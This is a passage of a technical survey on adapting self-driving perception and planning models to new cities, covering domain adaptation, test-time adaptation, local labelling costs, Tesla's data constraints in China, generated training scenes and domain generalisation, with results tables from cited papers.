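*What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?* (Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman, 2025) tested such a method for segmentation, *VFM-UDA++* (Englert and Dubbelman, 2025), which builds on a model pretrained on a large and varied set of images. The method gives less weight to unlabelled images in which the teacher is confident about only a small share of the pixels. It also hides patches of the images from the student, which has to predict the teacher's labels for the hidden parts from their surroundings. A penalty keeps the student's features close to those of the pretrained model, so that the student doesn't lose what it learned in pretraining.

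The target was Cityscapes. One of the labelled sources, GTA5, consists of images from a video game. The table gives the mean IoU. For comparison, a model trained on all the Cityscapes labels scores about 85.

| Labelled training data | No adaptation | One round of self-training | Teacher and student |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA5 | 71.8 | 73.6 | 79.8 |
| GTA5 and two other synthetic datasets | 79.7 | 80.7 | 81.5 |
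| BDD100K | 77.7 | not tested | 80.3 |
| BDD100K, Mapillary Vistas and ACDC | 83.0 | not tested | 82.7 |

With GTA5 as the only labelled data, the teacher and student gained 8 points, over four times as much as one round of self-training. The gain shrank as the labelled data became more varied, and there was no gain with three real datasets. When Englert and colleagues added more unlabelled Cityscapes recordings to the GTA5 experiment, the score fell slightly, from 79.8 to 79.5.

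These results are a strong argument against adapting by default, although they cover an easy case. Cityscapes shows ordinary European streets, and the method uses the same class list for source and target. A developer moving from Phoenix to Bangalore would have a harder target, with some classes that are missing from the source list.

### Current results for lidar

Lidar detectors still gain a lot from adaptation, but the gain depends heavily on the new sensor. *Multi-Modal Assistance for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation on Point Cloud 3D Object Detection* (Zhao, Liang and Yang, 2025) uses camera images to help a lidar teacher and student during training, though the finished detector needs only lidar. A pretrained image detector finds distant cars that the lidar teacher misses, and the system turns these detections into extra 3D labels beyond 30 metres. The system also trains the lidar features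 to match image features and text descriptions of the same object, which change less between datasets than point clouds do.

The table gives 3D AP for cars, at an IoU threshold of 0.7, with the PV-RCNN detector:

| Trained on → tested on | No adaptation | *ST3D* | Zhao and colleagues | Trained locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes → KITTI | 37.2 | 70.9 | 78.1 | 82.5 |
| Waymo → KITTI | 22.0 | 64.8 | 72.7 | 82.5 |
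| Waymo → nuScenes | 21.5 | 23.0 | 27.0 | 38.6 |

The newer method closed 90 per cent of the gap from nuScenes to KITTI and 84 per cent from Waymo to KITTI, but only 32 per cent from Waymo to nuScenes. That is up from 9 per cent with *ST3D*, but most of the loss remains. A teacher model can't label a car well when few lidar points hit it, and Yang and colleagues had already concluded that the density of the target's point cloud matters more than that of the source.

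Distance has a similar effect. When another detector, PointPillars, was adapted from Waymo to KITTI, the extra labels from images raised the 3D score from 24.6 to 27.9 for cars between 30 and 60 metres away. Beyond 60 metres, the score rose only from 0.2 to 0.7, so the detector still located almost no distant cars accurately.

*Towards Cross-Platform Generalization* (2026) still uses *ST3D* as a component. It first trains a detector on labelled source data, then applies *ST3D* to the unlabelled target data with a separate confidence threshold for each class. A single threshold that suits cars could remove nearly all the labels for a class that the detector recognises with less confidence.

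### Adapting during the drive

All the methods so far need recordings in advance. Test-time adaptation updates the model while it runs, from the data it is receiving. A common approach is to make the model more decisive by reducing its entropy. For an object with score *q*, the entropy is

*E*(*q*) = −*q* ln *q* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*).

The entropy of a score is highest at 0.5 and falls towards zero as the score approaches 0 or 1. Raising a pedestrian's score from 0.6 to 0.9 reduces the entropy from 0.67 to 0.33, and so does lowering a half-recognised cow's score from 0.4 to 0.1. Reducing entropy therefore makes the model more certain whether or not it is right.

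Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, combine entropy with a second signal. One frame ago the model predicted where the car would be now, and the system can compare that prediction with the car's actual position. For each frame, it does the following:

1. It computes the entropy of the perception outputs plus the squared error of the earlier position prediction.
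2. It proposes a small change to selected normalisation layers, which rescale and shift the numbers inside the network. In SparseDrive this affects 7,680 of 86.14 million parameters.
3. It limits each parameter to within 0.005 of a moving average of its recent values.
4. It accepts the change only if the position error gets smaller, and otherwise restores the old values.
5. At the end of the scene, it resets the model to its original state.

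The update takes about 18 milliseconds per frame for SparseDrive. (The paper gives the average share of changed parameters as 0.11 per cent, but its own counts come to about 0.01 per cent.)

Fang and colleagues tested how SparseDrive handles a change of city by training it only on the Boston part of nuScenes and running it in three districts of Singapore. Path error (the distance from the human driver's path) and collision rate are open-loop measures of end-to-end driving.

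| Place | Path error before → after | Collision rate before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% |
| Holland Village | 1.32 → 1.25 m | 0.51 → 0.47% |
| One-North | 1.06 → 0.90 m | 0.45 → 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 → 0.98 m | 0.10 → 0.06% |

Adaptation reduced path error in every district, but it removed only 10 to 36 per cent of the difference from Boston. Some of that difference may come from harder roads, but there was no model trained in Singapore to compare with. It is also unclear from the scores whether the model detected more objects after adaptation or planned better paths from the same detections.

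Another experiment used difficult encounters with other traffic, which make up less than 5 per cent of the Singapore test data. Adaptation reduced the collision rate on clear images from 1.15 to 0.29 per cent. However, adding artificial fog to the same scenes also reduced the rate before adaptation, to 0.51 per cent. Fog is unlikely to make driving safer, so the sample is probably too small for precise comparisons.

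The position signal may also work less well on a real car. A human drove the recorded routes, so each comparison gives the model some information about what a good driver did. A self-driving car follows the model's own plan, so a position check would partly compare the plan with itself. Fang and colleagues did test five models on ten routes with heavy image noise in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in which the planner controls the car. The overall driving score rose for all five models, and the number of routes with collisions fell for three. Where they had tried several settings, they reported the one that scored best after adaptation, so these results are optimistic.

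### Objections to changing a model on the road

**Validation** is the most practical difficulty. A developer tests a fixed set of weights, but a model that adapts on the road has different weights after every accepted update. Freezing most of the network leaves only a few thousand parameters to change, but these can still alter every output. The limit of 0.005 is also weaker than it looks, because it applies to the distance from a moving average that can itself move by up to 0.001 per frame. After 35 frames a parameter can be about 0.04 from its original value, and after an hour there is effectively no limit. The reset at the end of each scene keeps the total change small, so a developer would need to choose a maximum time between resets and test it.

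**Drift** can make an adapted model worse than the original. Fang and colleagues ran SparseDrive on noisy images with and without the safeguards in steps 3 and 4. In frames 21 to 25 of the scenes, the unadapted model had a path error of 1.33 metres. Adaptation reduced this to 1.28 metres with the safeguards but raised it to 1.39 metres without them. The acceptance test can miss harmful updates, because a change that improves the last predicted position may still lead to a collision. Adapting UniAD with only the position signal reduced path error but raised the collision rate from 0.95 to 0.99 per cent.

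Forgetting is a risk in offline adaptation too. *CriticalScenes* (2026) fine-tuned SparseDrive on generated near-collisions. On test scenarios of the same kind, the collision rate at three seconds fell from 10.82 to 7.69 per cent. On ordinary nuScenes scenes, it rose from 0.23 to 0.34 per cent, and the path error at three seconds rose from 0.95 to 1.62 metres. These results measure planning rather than perception. The adapted planner also had 27 template paths to choose from instead of 18, which may explain part of the change.

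Forgetting is avoidable, at least in segmentation. Englert and colleagues tested their models on WildDash2, a varied dataset that they used for neither training nor adaptation. The model trained on three real datasets scored 73.9 on WildDash2 before adaptation to Cityscapes and 74.7 afterwards. Developers can check for forgetting in a similar way by retesting every adapted model on data from the places it was originally trained on.

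A dirty lens or a faulty position sensor can look like a new environment, and the model may adapt to the fault when the car should report it. Fang and colleagues tested this with UniAD by adding motion blur to the images and errors to the car's recorded position and heading. With typical errors of 1 metre and 2 degrees, adaptation reduced the path error from 1.68 to 1.25 metres. With 4 metres and 10 degrees, the path error did not improve (4.05 metres before and 4.06 after), although the collision rate still fell. Reducing entropy also makes the model more confident, which can hide a fault from any monitor that relies on low confidence to detect it. Sensor checks therefore have to run before adaptation and be able to stop it. Fang and colleagues leave the question of when to start, pause and resume adaptation to future work.

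Offline updates avoid much of this. The car only records data, and engineers later adapt a copy of the model, test it on local and home data, and release it as a fixed version. This delays the update by days or weeks, which hardly matters for a new city because its vehicles and road layout will be much the same when the update arrives.

### Choosing a method

A team should first correct the differences it already knows about, such as car size, focal length and ground level. These corrections take little effort, and any errors left uncorrected will carry over into the pseudo-labels. The team should also label a small local test set with enough examples of each important class, because it can't tell from the model's confidence or the number of pseudo-labels whether adaptation has worked.

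If the unadapted model already does nearly as well on this set as a locally trained one could, adaptation may not be worth the effort. Englert and colleagues reach that conclusion for segmentation models with broad pretraining and varied labelled data, and keep adaptation as a fallback for large gaps. Where the gap is large but the classes are the same, offline teacher-student training is the best first choice. It is most promising when the new lidar is at least as dense as the one used at home. If the new lidar is much sparser, results from adapting models from Waymo to nuScenes suggest that adaptation will recover perhaps a third to a half of the loss.

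Test-time adaptation makes more sense for conditions that change faster than engineers can release an update. In artificial fog, Fang and colleagues' method reversed an average of 58 per cent of the loss in path accuracy and 23 per cent of the increase in collisions across six models. These results make it worth testing on a copy of the model that runs in the car without controlling it.

The team needs labels for any class that the model lacks. A small number of labels can work well when combined with unlabelled data. With 186 labelled Cityscapes images and the rest unlabelled, Englert and colleagues' method scored 84.7, the same as a model trained on sixteen times as many labels.

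## Collecting or generating data for a new place

A team that has adapted a detector to Bangalore with unlabelled recordings still needs labelled examples of auto-rickshaws. It can record real auto-rickshaws and pay people to label them, or generate artificial scenes that contain them. Recording takes time and legal permission. Generated scenes are quicker to make but harder to trust, because the team doesn't know in advance which details the generator gets wrong.

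### Survey drives and staged scenes

On a survey drive, a person drives a car with the full set of sensors through the new place and records everything. Labelling the recordings usually takes much longer than the driving. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, and at the 3.3 hours per image that ACDC's annotators needed, labelling every pixel of that hour's images would take about 119,000 hours. A team therefore records much more than it labels, and plans its drives to fill the empty rows in its gap list.

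When a condition is rare at home, it helps to collect data where it is common. *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes how Waymo drove in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra over several years, collecting tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions. That is less than a thousandth of the 100 million autonomous miles that Waymo says its current system builds on, so even a very large archive would contain little snow without such trips. Waymo also sorts winter roads into types, including ploughed roads, tyre tracks, slush and ice, which gives it separate categories to collect data for.

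Waymo also stages conditions that are too dangerous or too rare to wait for. On closed courses, its engineers make the car lose grip on ice. After the snow melts, they continue in simulation, with cases such as the once-in-a-century snowfall in New Orleans. Staging also helps perception because engineers who place the objects already know much of what the labels should contain, but every staged scene has the same few backgrounds.

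Waymo claims that its models can now distinguish snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, and that the car slows down when it detects less grip. It gives no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how often the car mistakes ice for wet asphalt. The programme does show that data from one place can be useful in another with similar conditions. Snow in Michigan looks much like snow in Denver, so Waymo could collect snow data before it had a service in any snowy city. It couldn't collect data for Bangalore's traffic this way, because no place in the United States has similar traffic.

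### How many local labels it takes

*Train in Germany, Test in The USA* found that ten labelled local scenes could recover much of the accuracy that detectors lost between countries. *Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation Using Target-Oriented Domain Augmentation for 3D Object Detection* (2024) measured how a lidar detector's accuracy grows with more local labels when it is moved from Waymo's data to nuScenes. The paper compares training on the local labels alone, training on them together with Waymo's labelled data, and its own method, TODA. The scores are AP for cars, which counts a box as correct if its centre is close enough to the true one, so errors in box size don't affect the scores.

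| Labelled nuScenes frames | Local labels only | Pooled with Waymo data | TODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | failed | 50.3 | 69.7 |
| 56 | failed | 52.2 | 71.8 |
| 141 | 36.0 | 47.5 | 73.7 |
| 282 | 37.2 | 51.4 | 75.6 |
| 1,407 | 61.0 | 57.7 | 79.0 |
| 2,813 | 65.6 | 59.4 | 79.3 |

The detector trained only on Waymo scored 42.6, and one trained on all of the roughly 28,000 labelled nuScenes frames scored 78.4. A team with 282 local frames would do better to use the Waymo detector unchanged than to train on those frames alone. Pooling the two datasets helps at first, but with 1,407 local frames it does worse than training on the local frames alone, probably because the 160,000 Waymo frames outnumber them.

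TODA makes better use of the same labels in two stages. It first thins the Waymo scans to match the sparser nuScenes lidar, then combines sectors of scans from both datasets into single training scenes. A teacher model trained on these scenes labels the remaining nuScenes frames. In the second stage, a student model learns from those labels while the program shifts, adds and removes points to make the unlabelled frames resemble the labelled ones. With 282 labelled frames, the first stage raised the score from 51.4 to 71.2 and the second raised it to 75.6.

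The first 28 labelled frames closed three-quarters of the gap, while increasing the number from 282 to 1,407 added only 3.4 points. With a different detector and a strict 3D overlap test, TODA closed 73 per cent of the gap using 282 labelled frames, compared with 33 per cent for the best method without local labels. A few labels are therefore especially valuable in this transfer, where the sparse lidar makes it hard for a detector to label its own data.

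These numbers cover only cars, which appear in most frames. If a hand cart appeared in one frame out of 200, a random sample of 282 frames would contain one or two, and a team that wanted 100 examples would have to label about 20,000. It makes more sense to search the recordings for likely hand carts and label those. *FrameScope* (2026), a method for choosing which frames to label, reached a score of 0.494 with 10 per cent of the frames, roughly 90 per cent of its score with all of them. The experiment involved conditions that changed over time, so the saving in a new city could be larger or smaller.

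Fine-tuning on so few frames can also make a detector lose what it learned in pretraining. *Finetuning Pre-trained Model with Limited Data for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2024) adapts a pretrained detector with about 100 local frames. The method penalises the adapted detector when its internal representation of objects and their surroundings moves too far from the pretrained one. The paper reports significant gains on Waymo and KITTI.

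At ACDC's rate, labelling the 186 Cityscapes images that Englert and colleagues used for segmentation would take 614 hours, or about 15 weeks for one person. A company opening a service in one city could afford that, but the cost would add up over hundreds of cities.

*When the City Teaches the Car* (2026) proposes getting local labels from roadside sensors. A sensor on a pole always has the same background, so a model can learn without manual labels to pick out whatever moves against it. Passing cars would then use the sensor's detections as training labels for their own recordings. The paper is a feasibility study, and a city would first have to install the sensors.

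### Tesla's recordings in China

A company may also have plenty of local recordings but be unable to use them. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise, depends on video from customers' cars. *特斯拉V14在华开启推送，FSD这次终于来了？* (Lin 林, 2026) reports that Tesla announced in May 2021 that it would store all data from cars sold in mainland China inside the country, and that it completed a data centre in Shanghai that October. Tesla could store the video there but could not train on it.

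On 29 January 2025, Tesla's chief executive Elon Musk told investors that China would not let the company take training video abroad and that the US government would not let it train in China. Hetzner (2025) reports in *Elon Musk’s dream of Tesla robotaxis has been stymied in China* that Tesla was instead training on internet videos of Chinese streets. A model can learn from such videos what Chinese signs and vehicles look like, but they are less useful for learning distances because the cameras' focal lengths and positions are unknown and the footage rarely covers all sides of the car.

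Musk named bus lanes as one of the biggest challenges. Many are closed to other traffic only at certain hours, and a driver who enters at the wrong time gets an automatic fine. To avoid the fine, the system has to detect the lane, read the hours and apply the rule, and you can't tell from a fine alone which of these steps failed.

Tesla released a limited version for city streets on 25 February 2025. Automotive World collected early reports of errors, including a video by the car blogger Chen Zhen, whose Tesla earned seven fines in one drive. Cars used bicycle lanes, crossed solid lines and went straight on from lanes meant for turning. The state-owned news outlet Shine compared three cars:

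| Car | Traffic violations | Driver interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD | 34 | 24 |
| Li Auto L7 | 14 | 9 |
| Aito M9 | 14 | 12 |

This is the closest thing to independent evidence about the 2025 version, but it is weak. It covers a single session and counts driving offences, so it can't distinguish a misread road arrow from a bad choice of lane. The two Chinese cars committed 14 violations each, although their makers had no comparable obstacle to using local data. Missing data may explain some of Tesla's 20 additional violations, but so may differences in sensors and software.

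By February 2026 Tesla could train on its Chinese recordings in China. Its vice president Grace Tao confirmed that a training centre was running there with enough computing power to develop driver assistance, but Electrek notes that she did not disclose the centre's size. According to Gasgoo's *Tesla Establishes AI Training Center in China, Escalating Autonomous Driving Localization Battle*, she also said that the data did not need to leave the country. TechNode's *Tesla insider says reports of Shanghai FSD data center shutdown are untrue* (2026) places the centre in Lingang and adds that Tesla was working with Baidu on high-definition maps.

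It is less clear whether the export rules had changed. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported in February that new rules allowed companies to send anonymised car data abroad for training. But in August, CleanTechnica's *Tesla FSD Hurdles in China & Secrecy in Europe* still said that Tesla could not do this, and cited analysts who considered data regulation a core obstacle.

Tesla also needed approval from Chinese regulators. In March 2025 it started a month-long free trial and paused it before the month was over. According to Reuters' *Tesla déploie une mise à jour de ses systèmes d'aide*, the company suspended the 2025 version until it had regulatory permission. The Financial Times had reported in February 2025 that China was holding back full approval as leverage in trade talks, according to Automotive World. Musk later predicted full approval for February or March 2026, and Tesla's finance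 chief then hoped for the third quarter, but both dates passed. The training centre had been running for about ten months when the wider release came, so a lack of local computing can't explain the whole delay.

That release began on 4 December 2026. TechNode's *Tesla begins FSD-based assisted-driving rollout in China* (2026) describes it as a Level 2 system, meaning the driver must supervise it continuously. It runs only on cars with Tesla's newer AI4 hardware, and drivers have to take over at motorway toll stations. TechNode cautions that the rollout does not prove that China has granted the broader approval Musk was seeking.

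Tesla warns in a notice, reproduced in IT之家's *6.4 万元特斯拉 TAD 辅助驾驶面向中国大陆车主分批推送*, that the system may fail to recognise traffic lights or road markings accurately, but the warning doesn't indicate how often this happens. Neither Tesla's statements nor the press reports compare recognition accuracy before and after local training. Repeating Shine's drive on the same streets, with lidar or human labels to check what the car recognised, would provide much better evidence than the existence of a training centre.

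### Generating images with CityGen

If a team has labelled scenes from home and unlabelled images from the new city, it can try to redraw the former in the style of the latter. The labels then carry over at no extra cost. CityGen, by Qian and colleagues, does this for a move from Singapore to Boston:

1. It takes a labelled Singapore scene and projects the lane lines from the HD map, along with the 3D boxes of vehicles and pedestrians, into each camera's view. The result, *M*, is a set of line drawings that fix where everything has to be.
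2. A vision-language model describes unlabelled images from Boston. The descriptions form a library of styles, covering things like buildings, plants and light.
3. A diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise step by step, starts from pure noise. At each step it receives one style *y* from the library and the drawings *M*.
4. The finished images show the Singapore layout with Boston's appearance. The program can repeat the process with other styles to get several versions of the same scene.
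5. Engineers pretrain the perception model on the generated images and then fine-tune it on the real Singapore ones.

The diffusion model learns by predicting the noise *ε* that the training program added to a real image:

loss = E ‖*ε*_θ(*Z*ₜ, *t* | *y*, *M*) − *ε*‖²

*Z*ₜ is the encoded image after *t* steps of added noise, and *ε*_θ is the model's prediction. To keep objects in place, a second set of small networks converts *M* into numbers that the program adds to the features in every block of the diffusion model. If the program supplied the drawings only at the start, lane edges could drift away from their labels.

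Qian and colleagues tested CityGen on their CityTransfer-Bench, with these results in Boston:

| Training data | Detection, mean AP | Segmentation, mean IoU | Path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 10.18 | 43.47 | 1.045 m | 0.442% |
| + image augmentation | 11.39 | 45.60 | 1.034 m | 0.353% |
| + DriveDreamer | 9.97 | 44.48 | 1.048 m | 0.495% |
| + Epona | 12.29 | 46.85 | 0.997 m | 0.443% |
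| + CityGen, Singapore styles | 11.24 | 46.12 | 1.169 m | 0.436% |
| + CityGen, Boston styles | 13.06 | 50.84 | 0.984 m | 0.350% |
| Both cities | 16.45 | 76.01 | 0.871 m | 0.373% |

CityGen closed 46 per cent of the measured gap in detection and 23 per cent in segmentation. Almost two-thirds of each gain disappeared when the researchers used descriptions of Singapore instead of Boston, so most of the benefit came from information about Boston, the new city. In planning, ordinary image augmentation reduced collisions almost as much as CityGen did. The paper gives one score per method and no margin of error, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

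With 20 per cent of the labelled Singapore data, CityGen reached 11.18 in detection, a point more than the detector trained on all the Singapore data without generated images, but the path error rose to 1.147 metres. Pretraining the detector on generated images took about 12 hours on eight A800 GPUs, which is short compared with months of labelling.

The method can't change much besides appearance. The roads, traffic and box sizes still come from Singapore, so the generated cars drive on the left and are the same length as cars there. An auto-rickshaw would appear only if someone had labelled one in the source data. Qian and colleagues don't say which images they used to train the diffusion model. If these included labelled scenes from Boston, a team moving to a city with no labels should expect smaller gains.

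### World models

A driving world model generates a scene and then continues it in response to what the car does, so engineers can use it as a simulator. In February, Waymo (2026) announced one called the Waymo World Model, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied set of videos to generate interactive 3D environments. Waymo trained it further to output lidar data as well as camera images.

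Engineers can control the Waymo model in three ways. They can change the car's actions, for example to see whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way. They can alter the road layout, the traffic lights and the other road users. Or they can describe the weather, the time of day or an entire scene in words. Waymo's examples include an elephant, a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex.

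The older approach is to reconstruct a recorded drive in 3D and move a virtual car through it. The images degrade if the car strays too far from the original route, because the cameras never recorded what lies there. A world model can fill in the missing parts, but only by guessing.

The model can also convert phone or dashcam video into a simulation with the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded. This could be its most useful feature for a new place, because a team could film Bangalore before shipping a car there, and the auto-rickshaws in the simulation would at least come from real footage.

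Waymo claims that the model helps it expand to new places, but its announcement contains only demonstrations. It doesn't report detection scores with and without the generated scenes, or compare the generated lidar points with real ones. Outside Waymo, CityTransfer-Bench tested smaller world models. Epona raised detection by 2.1 points, while DriveDreamer lowered it slightly, so realistic-looking scenes don't reliably improve perception. These results are weak evidence about a model as large as Waymo's.

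### Practising on the map of a new city

Some of the data a developer needs for a new city concerns driving rather than recognition. NOMAD, by Wang and colleagues (February 2026), replaces recordings of local drivers with practice in a simulator. It needs only a lane-level map and rough figures for speed limits and traffic density:

1. A driving policy learns to imitate human drivers in Boston.
2. A program places vehicles on the lanes of a Singapore map and gives each one a destination. In the experiment it created 25,600 scenarios.
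3. Copies of the policy drive all the vehicles at once. Each gets a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and a penalty of 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road.
4. The policy learns from these rewards, with a further penalty for giving up actions that the Boston policy considered likely.

In simplified form, training maximises

reward − *λ* · *D*_KL(*π*₀ ‖ *π*),

where *π*₀ is the Boston policy, *π* the adapted one, and *D*_KL a measure of how far they differ. With *λ* at 0.08, the policy could learn to keep left while still accelerating and steering roughly like a human driver. Policies trained without the Boston policy also reached their destinations, but their movements were less realistic.

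The success rate in Singapore rose from 42 per cent to between 87 and 94 per cent, depending on the version of the policy. Imitating 3,200 recorded Singapore scenarios achieved only 55 per cent. Most of the improvement came from staying on the road, which the policy left in 36.0 per cent of the scenarios before adaptation and 0.9 per cent after. Using Singapore's map mattered, since the same practice on Boston's roads helped much less. A run took 72 hours of computing on A100 GPUs.

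None of this tests perception, so a car that combined NOMAD with a detector that misses hand carts could still hit them. Wang and colleagues add that maps can omit details such as kerbside parking, and that local driving customs are hard to capture from a map. They present the method as a cheap way to adapt a policy and do not claim that the result is ready for the road.

### What a generator can know

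The main objection to generated data is that a generator is limited by its own training data. A model trained on few images of hand carts may still produce a convincing one with the wheels too small or the load in the wrong place. A detector trained on that image would learn the wrong shape, even though the label was exact. Wang and colleagues warn that a system that uses a world model to create driving scenarios worldwide may produce inaccurate scenes for cities missing from the model's training data. Generated tests have the same weakness, because a detector can pass all of them and still miss hand carts on the street if the generator never produces any.

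Waymo reasonably replies that the generator's training data doesn't have to come from its fleet. Genie 3 learned from videos of far more than American roads, so it can generate an elephant even though no Waymo car has recorded one. Tesla similarly describes a vision network trained on millions of internet videos in its release notes for FSD version 15, quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), and claims 25 times fewer critical interventions. That figure is Tesla's own, and it applies to a later version than the one Lin reports for China.

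The reply is convincing for the appearance of things that people often film. It is weaker for places with little footage, such as much of Africa, and for lidar, because ordinary video contains no laser measurements. Waymo's model has to infer the lidar points on an elephant from recordings of other objects. Engineers also still have to find out locally how often cattle walk onto a road, because they can't rely on a generator for that.

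A team working in Bangalore can test whether the reply holds there by training one detector with generated auto-rickshaws and one without, then running both on real, labelled recordings from the city. A fair comparison also needs a third detector, trained on as many real labelled frames as the budget for generating data would buy. This third detector may be hard to beat, since TODA gained 27 points from 28 labelled frames and additional unlabelled ones.

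## Training on broader data to need less local data

A developer could avoid much of the local recording and labelling if its model had already learned from enough other places. Researchers call this domain generalisation. Unlike domain adaptation, whether offline or during the drive, it uses no data from the new place. In *Multimodal 3D Object Detection on Unseen Domains*, Hegde, Lohit and colleagues (2025) consider this the more realistic problem. An adapted model suits only one place, so engineers have to repeat the work for the next, and they can't always predict what conditions a car will encounter.

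Target data can still influence the model by accident, for example if a team uses scores from Bangalore to decide when to stop training or which version to keep. The usual safeguard is to train on all places but one, test on that one, and repeat with a different place left out each time.

### Several datasets with one list of classes

Soum-Fontez, Deschaud and Goulette (2023), in *MDT3D*, ran this kind of test on four lidar datasets: KITTI, nuScenes, Waymo and ONCE, which comes from Chinese cities. They trained each detector as follows:

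1. They replaced each dataset's own classes with a shared list of five: small, medium and large vehicles, two-wheelers and pedestrians. Waymo has only one vehicle class, so a program sorted its vehicles into three groups by volume.
2. They drew the same number of scans from each of three datasets, so that Waymo, by far the largest, would not dominate.
3. They copied labelled objects from one dataset into scans from another. The detector then had to recognise a truck without its usual street around it.
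4. They tested the detector on the fourth dataset.

Every detector, including those trained on a single dataset, processed about a million scans during training, so the results reflect the variety of the data more than its volume. The table gives mean AP for the CenterPoint detector.

| Tested on | Average of three single-dataset detectors | Best single-dataset detector | Three datasets together | Trained locally |
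|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 29.9 | 43.0 | 41.8 | 47.4 |
| ONCE | 16.5 | 28.8 | 38.2 | 60.2 |
| nuScenes | 4.9 | 7.2 | 11.0 | 18.4 |
| Waymo | 5.6 | 13.0 | 6.4 | 40.2 |

The detector trained on a mix of datasets beat the average single-dataset detector on all four targets. It beat the best single-dataset detector on only two, and it never matched a detector trained on local data. The comparison with the average is relevant because a team without local labels can't test which single dataset is best and would have to guess.

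Mixing alone contributed little to the gain on ONCE. Without the copied objects, the mixed detector scored 28.6, about the same as a detector trained on Waymo alone. When Soum-Fontez and colleagues trained both for three and a half times as long, the mixed detector scored only slightly higher, at 32.0 compared with 29.8. Copying objects into unfamiliar scenes raised the score to 38.2 with the normal amount of training, which suggests that much of the problem was the detector's reliance on objects' usual surroundings.

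The results for individual classes show what the pool lacked. On ONCE, the mixed detector scored 26.8 for two-wheelers, compared with 74.8 for the local one. An average ONCE scan contains 6.3 cyclists, while scans in the other three datasets contain 0.2 or 0.3. Different labelling rules account for some of the gap, because ONCE's boxes cover the bicycle without the rider, unlike KITTI's. On KITTI, a detector trained on ONCE alone scored 55.5 for small vehicles, but the mixed detector scored only 35.2. The average car in ONCE is 4.4 metres long, which is closer to KITTI's average than those of nuScenes and Waymo are, so adding those two datasets probably made the predicted boxes fit German cars less well. A larger pool helps if it includes data similar to the new place, but it can hurt if the added data outweighs the similar data.

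### Adding camera images

Lidar and cameras tend to fail for different reasons. A lidar with a different number of laser beams produces a different pattern of points, while changes in light alter camera images but barely affect lidar. Hegde and colleagues therefore combined the two in a network that projects each occupied cell of the lidar grid into the camera image, averages the image features around that spot and merges them with the lidar features. The network repeats this at several stages. During training, an extra penalty makes the features of cars from different datasets more similar to each other and less similar to those of pedestrians and cyclists.

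They tested the Voxel R-CNN detector on Waymo after training it on Lyft, an American dataset, or on Lyft and KITTI together. The extra penalty applied only when they trained on both. These are 3D AP scores for objects of moderate difficulty:

| Training data | Sensors | Cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyft | Lidar | 45.2 | 28.7 | 22.8 |
| Lyft | Lidar and camera | 54.9 | 38.5 | 31.4 |
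| Lyft and KITTI | Lidar | 28.1 | 43.4 | 43.5 |
| Lyft and KITTI | Lidar and camera | 46.6 | 46.9 | 49.0 |
| Waymo | Lidar and camera | 74.7 | 58.3 | 72.0 |

Camera images improved results in every row where the comparison is possible. The second dataset improved results for pedestrians and cyclists but worsened them for cars. Hegde and colleagues again suggest that this is because Lyft's cars are closer in size to Waymo's than KITTI's are.

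Cameras can also make transfer worse. When Hegde and colleagues trained on Waymo alone and tested on KITTI, adding images lowered the score for cars from 15.0 to 6.0. Differences between the cameras may be part of the reason, since engineers have to align focal lengths before they can safely pool camera datasets. The best score for cars on KITTI without training on KITTI data was 35.9, less than half the 82.7 from training on KITTI with lidar alone.

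### The detector's design

A better network could in principle learn more from the same data. *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors* (Eskandar, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared nine lidar detectors on six changes of place, weather or sensor resolution. VOTR-TSD had the highest mean AP for cars, at 41.3, compared with 29.4 for the weakest detector, PointRCNN. VOTR-TSD combines a transformer (a network that relates distant parts of a scene to each other) with detailed features of individual points.

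From Waymo to KITTI, however, all nine did badly on cars, with scores between 5.0 and 21.3. A much simpler change had a bigger effect. Many detectors start from an anchor, a template box that they shift and stretch to fit each object. Eskandar and colleagues left the trained networks alone and changed only the size of this template:

| Detector | Waymo → KITTI, before and after | Waymo → nuScenes, before and after |
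|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 10.5 → 65.1 | 21.0 → 23.8 |
| SECOND | 16.4 → 66.8 | 18.7 → 21.3 |
| VOTR-TSD | 14.5 → 52.6 | 21.7 → 23.7 |

After the change, the two older and simpler detectors did better on KITTI than the transformer. But Eskandar and colleagues found the best template by trying sizes on labelled KITTI data, so this isn't domain generalisation. It shows that using a few local labels to set three numbers can help more than a better network. The template made little difference on nuScenes, where cars are about the same size as in the Waymo data and the lidar is sparser.

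They also tried *ST3D*'s random resizing of cars during training, which needs no local data. This raised SECOND's score on KITTI from 16.4 to 41.9, but lowered it on nuScenes from 18.7 to 14.1 and on Waymo itself from 57.4 to 49.0. Preparing a model for many places can therefore make it less accurate in the place its training data came from. Broad data gave a more encouraging result in bad weather, where extra scans recorded in clear weather improved detection more than training on bad-weather scans did.

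### Features from pretrained image models

Driving datasets are small and uniform compared with the images on the internet. Englert and colleagues took a broadly pretrained image model and trained it for segmentation on three real datasets other than Cityscapes. When tested on Cityscapes, it scored within about two points of a model trained on Cityscapes itself. This result is the best support so far for the claim that varied data can replace local data, although Cityscapes is an easy target.

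Vision-language models learn from images paired with text. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of CLIP trained on 2.32 billion images with English captions. CLIP turns an image and a caption into two lists of numbers, and training brings the lists closer together if the caption belongs to the image. Captions for a cow in snow and a cow on a beach both mention a cow, so the model learns features that the two pictures share. A driving model that uses these features may respond sensibly to a cow on the road even if its own training data contains no cows. Captions rarely state how far away the cow is, so the driving model still has to learn distances from driving data.

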